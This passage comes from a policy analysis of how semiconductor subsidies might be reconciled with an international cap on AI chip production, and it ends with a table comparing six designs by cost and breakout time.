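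Most factory jobs would survive if fabs switched to other chips. The CHIPS Act's training money, a total of $293 million for 13 of the 19 companies with awards, would also remain useful. Jobs in HBM and AI chip packaging would be harder to protect, and construction jobs would disappear as companies cancelled new fabs.

Subsidies could no longer aim to increase AI computing power, because a cap would restrict that growth. Some American companies want subsidies mainly for this purpose, as OpenAI's request for a data centre tax credit shows, and no design can give OpenAI the growth it wants while enforcing a strict limit on new AI chips.

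A cap would only partly conflict with the goal of lower prices, because it would make AI chips more expensive but would probably make memory and phone processors cheaper. Subsidies may not reduce prices much anyway if they move production to more expensive places. A commentary in Fortune (2025) argued that bringing manufacturing home carelessly would "significantly increase chip costs". It also warned that the whole chip industry now depends on AI growth, which suggests that a cap could lead some companies to ask for more public money.

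The government could still help particular users by subsidising access to AI chips instead of their production. CNAS proposes more money for a national programme that gives researchers computing power. The programme received $30 million for fiscal year 2026. Under a cap, the extra money would give researchers a larger share of a fixed supply and raise the price for everyone else.

### The case against any compromise

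Some advocates of a cap might say that any new leading-edge fab would defeat it. Even if a government promises that the fab will make only phone chips, it can break that promise in a day, while the fab will last for years. The fab's owner, workers and host region would all gain from weakening the cap, and each new host country could leave the agreement. Barnett rates losing the ability to track new chip production as difficult to reverse, and recommends acting early because nobody knows where the point of no return is.

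Like the worry about dispersal, this argument has less force in the United States or Taiwan. The example fab would add only 10–14% to TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity, so a cap that would fail with the new fab would already be at serious risk of failing without it. Stopping new subsidies would leave existing capacity in place, so someone who thinks even that capacity is too dangerous should support Krueger's plan to dismantle it. Barnett does not go this far, and would allow equipment to go to countries that are likely to accept verification.

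Many supporters of subsidies would instead drop the cap. John Neuffer, who heads the Semiconductor Industry Association, says the United States "must lead the world in semiconductors" to lead in economics, technology and security. Broadband Breakfast's *Industry Leaders Urge Congress to Boost Chip Policy to Win AI Race* quotes Jason Oxman, the head of another technology trade association, as saying that letting the tax credit expire would be "a disaster for manufacturers". Both men represent companies that benefit from the credit, but the security argument does not depend on their interests. The United States already relies heavily on Taiwan for advanced chips, and no major government has adopted a cap. If the United States gave up fabs now, it would accept a definite risk for an agreement that may never exist.

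That is a good argument against closing fabs before a cap has been agreed. It is a weaker argument for rejecting a cap altogether, because most of the designs would let a country keep making chips for its cars, phones and weapons. The main disagreement is over AI chips for military and economic power. If China did not join the cap, the United States could fall behind while gaining little safety. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause.

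If China did join, both countries would give up some AI computing power, and whether a cap is worthwhile would depend mainly on how dangerous advanced AI is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. Anyone who thinks the risk is that high has good reason to accept a less secure chip supply in return for an effective cap, but someone who thinks the risk is negligible has no reason to accept even the least demanding of these designs.

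### The six designs compared

A government could combine these designs, for example by requiring inspections now and including a right to close the fab in the same contract. The table covers each design separately, and its breakout times are rough estimates for the example fab.

| Design | What the subsidising state keeps | What the cap keeps | Who pays | Breakout time using this fab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
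| End leading-edge subsidies or move them to mature nodes | Its money, or more mature chips and jobs | One fewer leading-edge fab, unless the company builds it anyway | Chipmakers lose support; taxpayers fund any mature fabs | 4–7 years if nobody builds the fab |
| Close equal capacity elsewhere | A new fab, jobs and domestic supply | No growth in total capacity, but more host countries | Taxpayers, and the place that loses a fab | About 14 months for the new host |
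| Cap HBM or packaging | A logic fab making other chips | A limit on most AI chips, which new designs could weaken | Memory and packaging companies, and the governments that subsidise them | About 14–21 months with a packaging cap; possibly longer with an HBM cap |
| Require inspection without limiting output | The whole fab, including AI chips | Knowledge of where new chips go | Fab owners, and taxpayers for inspectors | About 5 months |
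| Subsidise the building and withhold machines | A faster start in an emergency | No output until members release machines | Mostly taxpayers | 3–5 years |
| Pay owners to close or idle fabs | Little supply and few jobs | Less usable capacity | Taxpayers | 1½–3 years if idle; 4–7 years if demolished |
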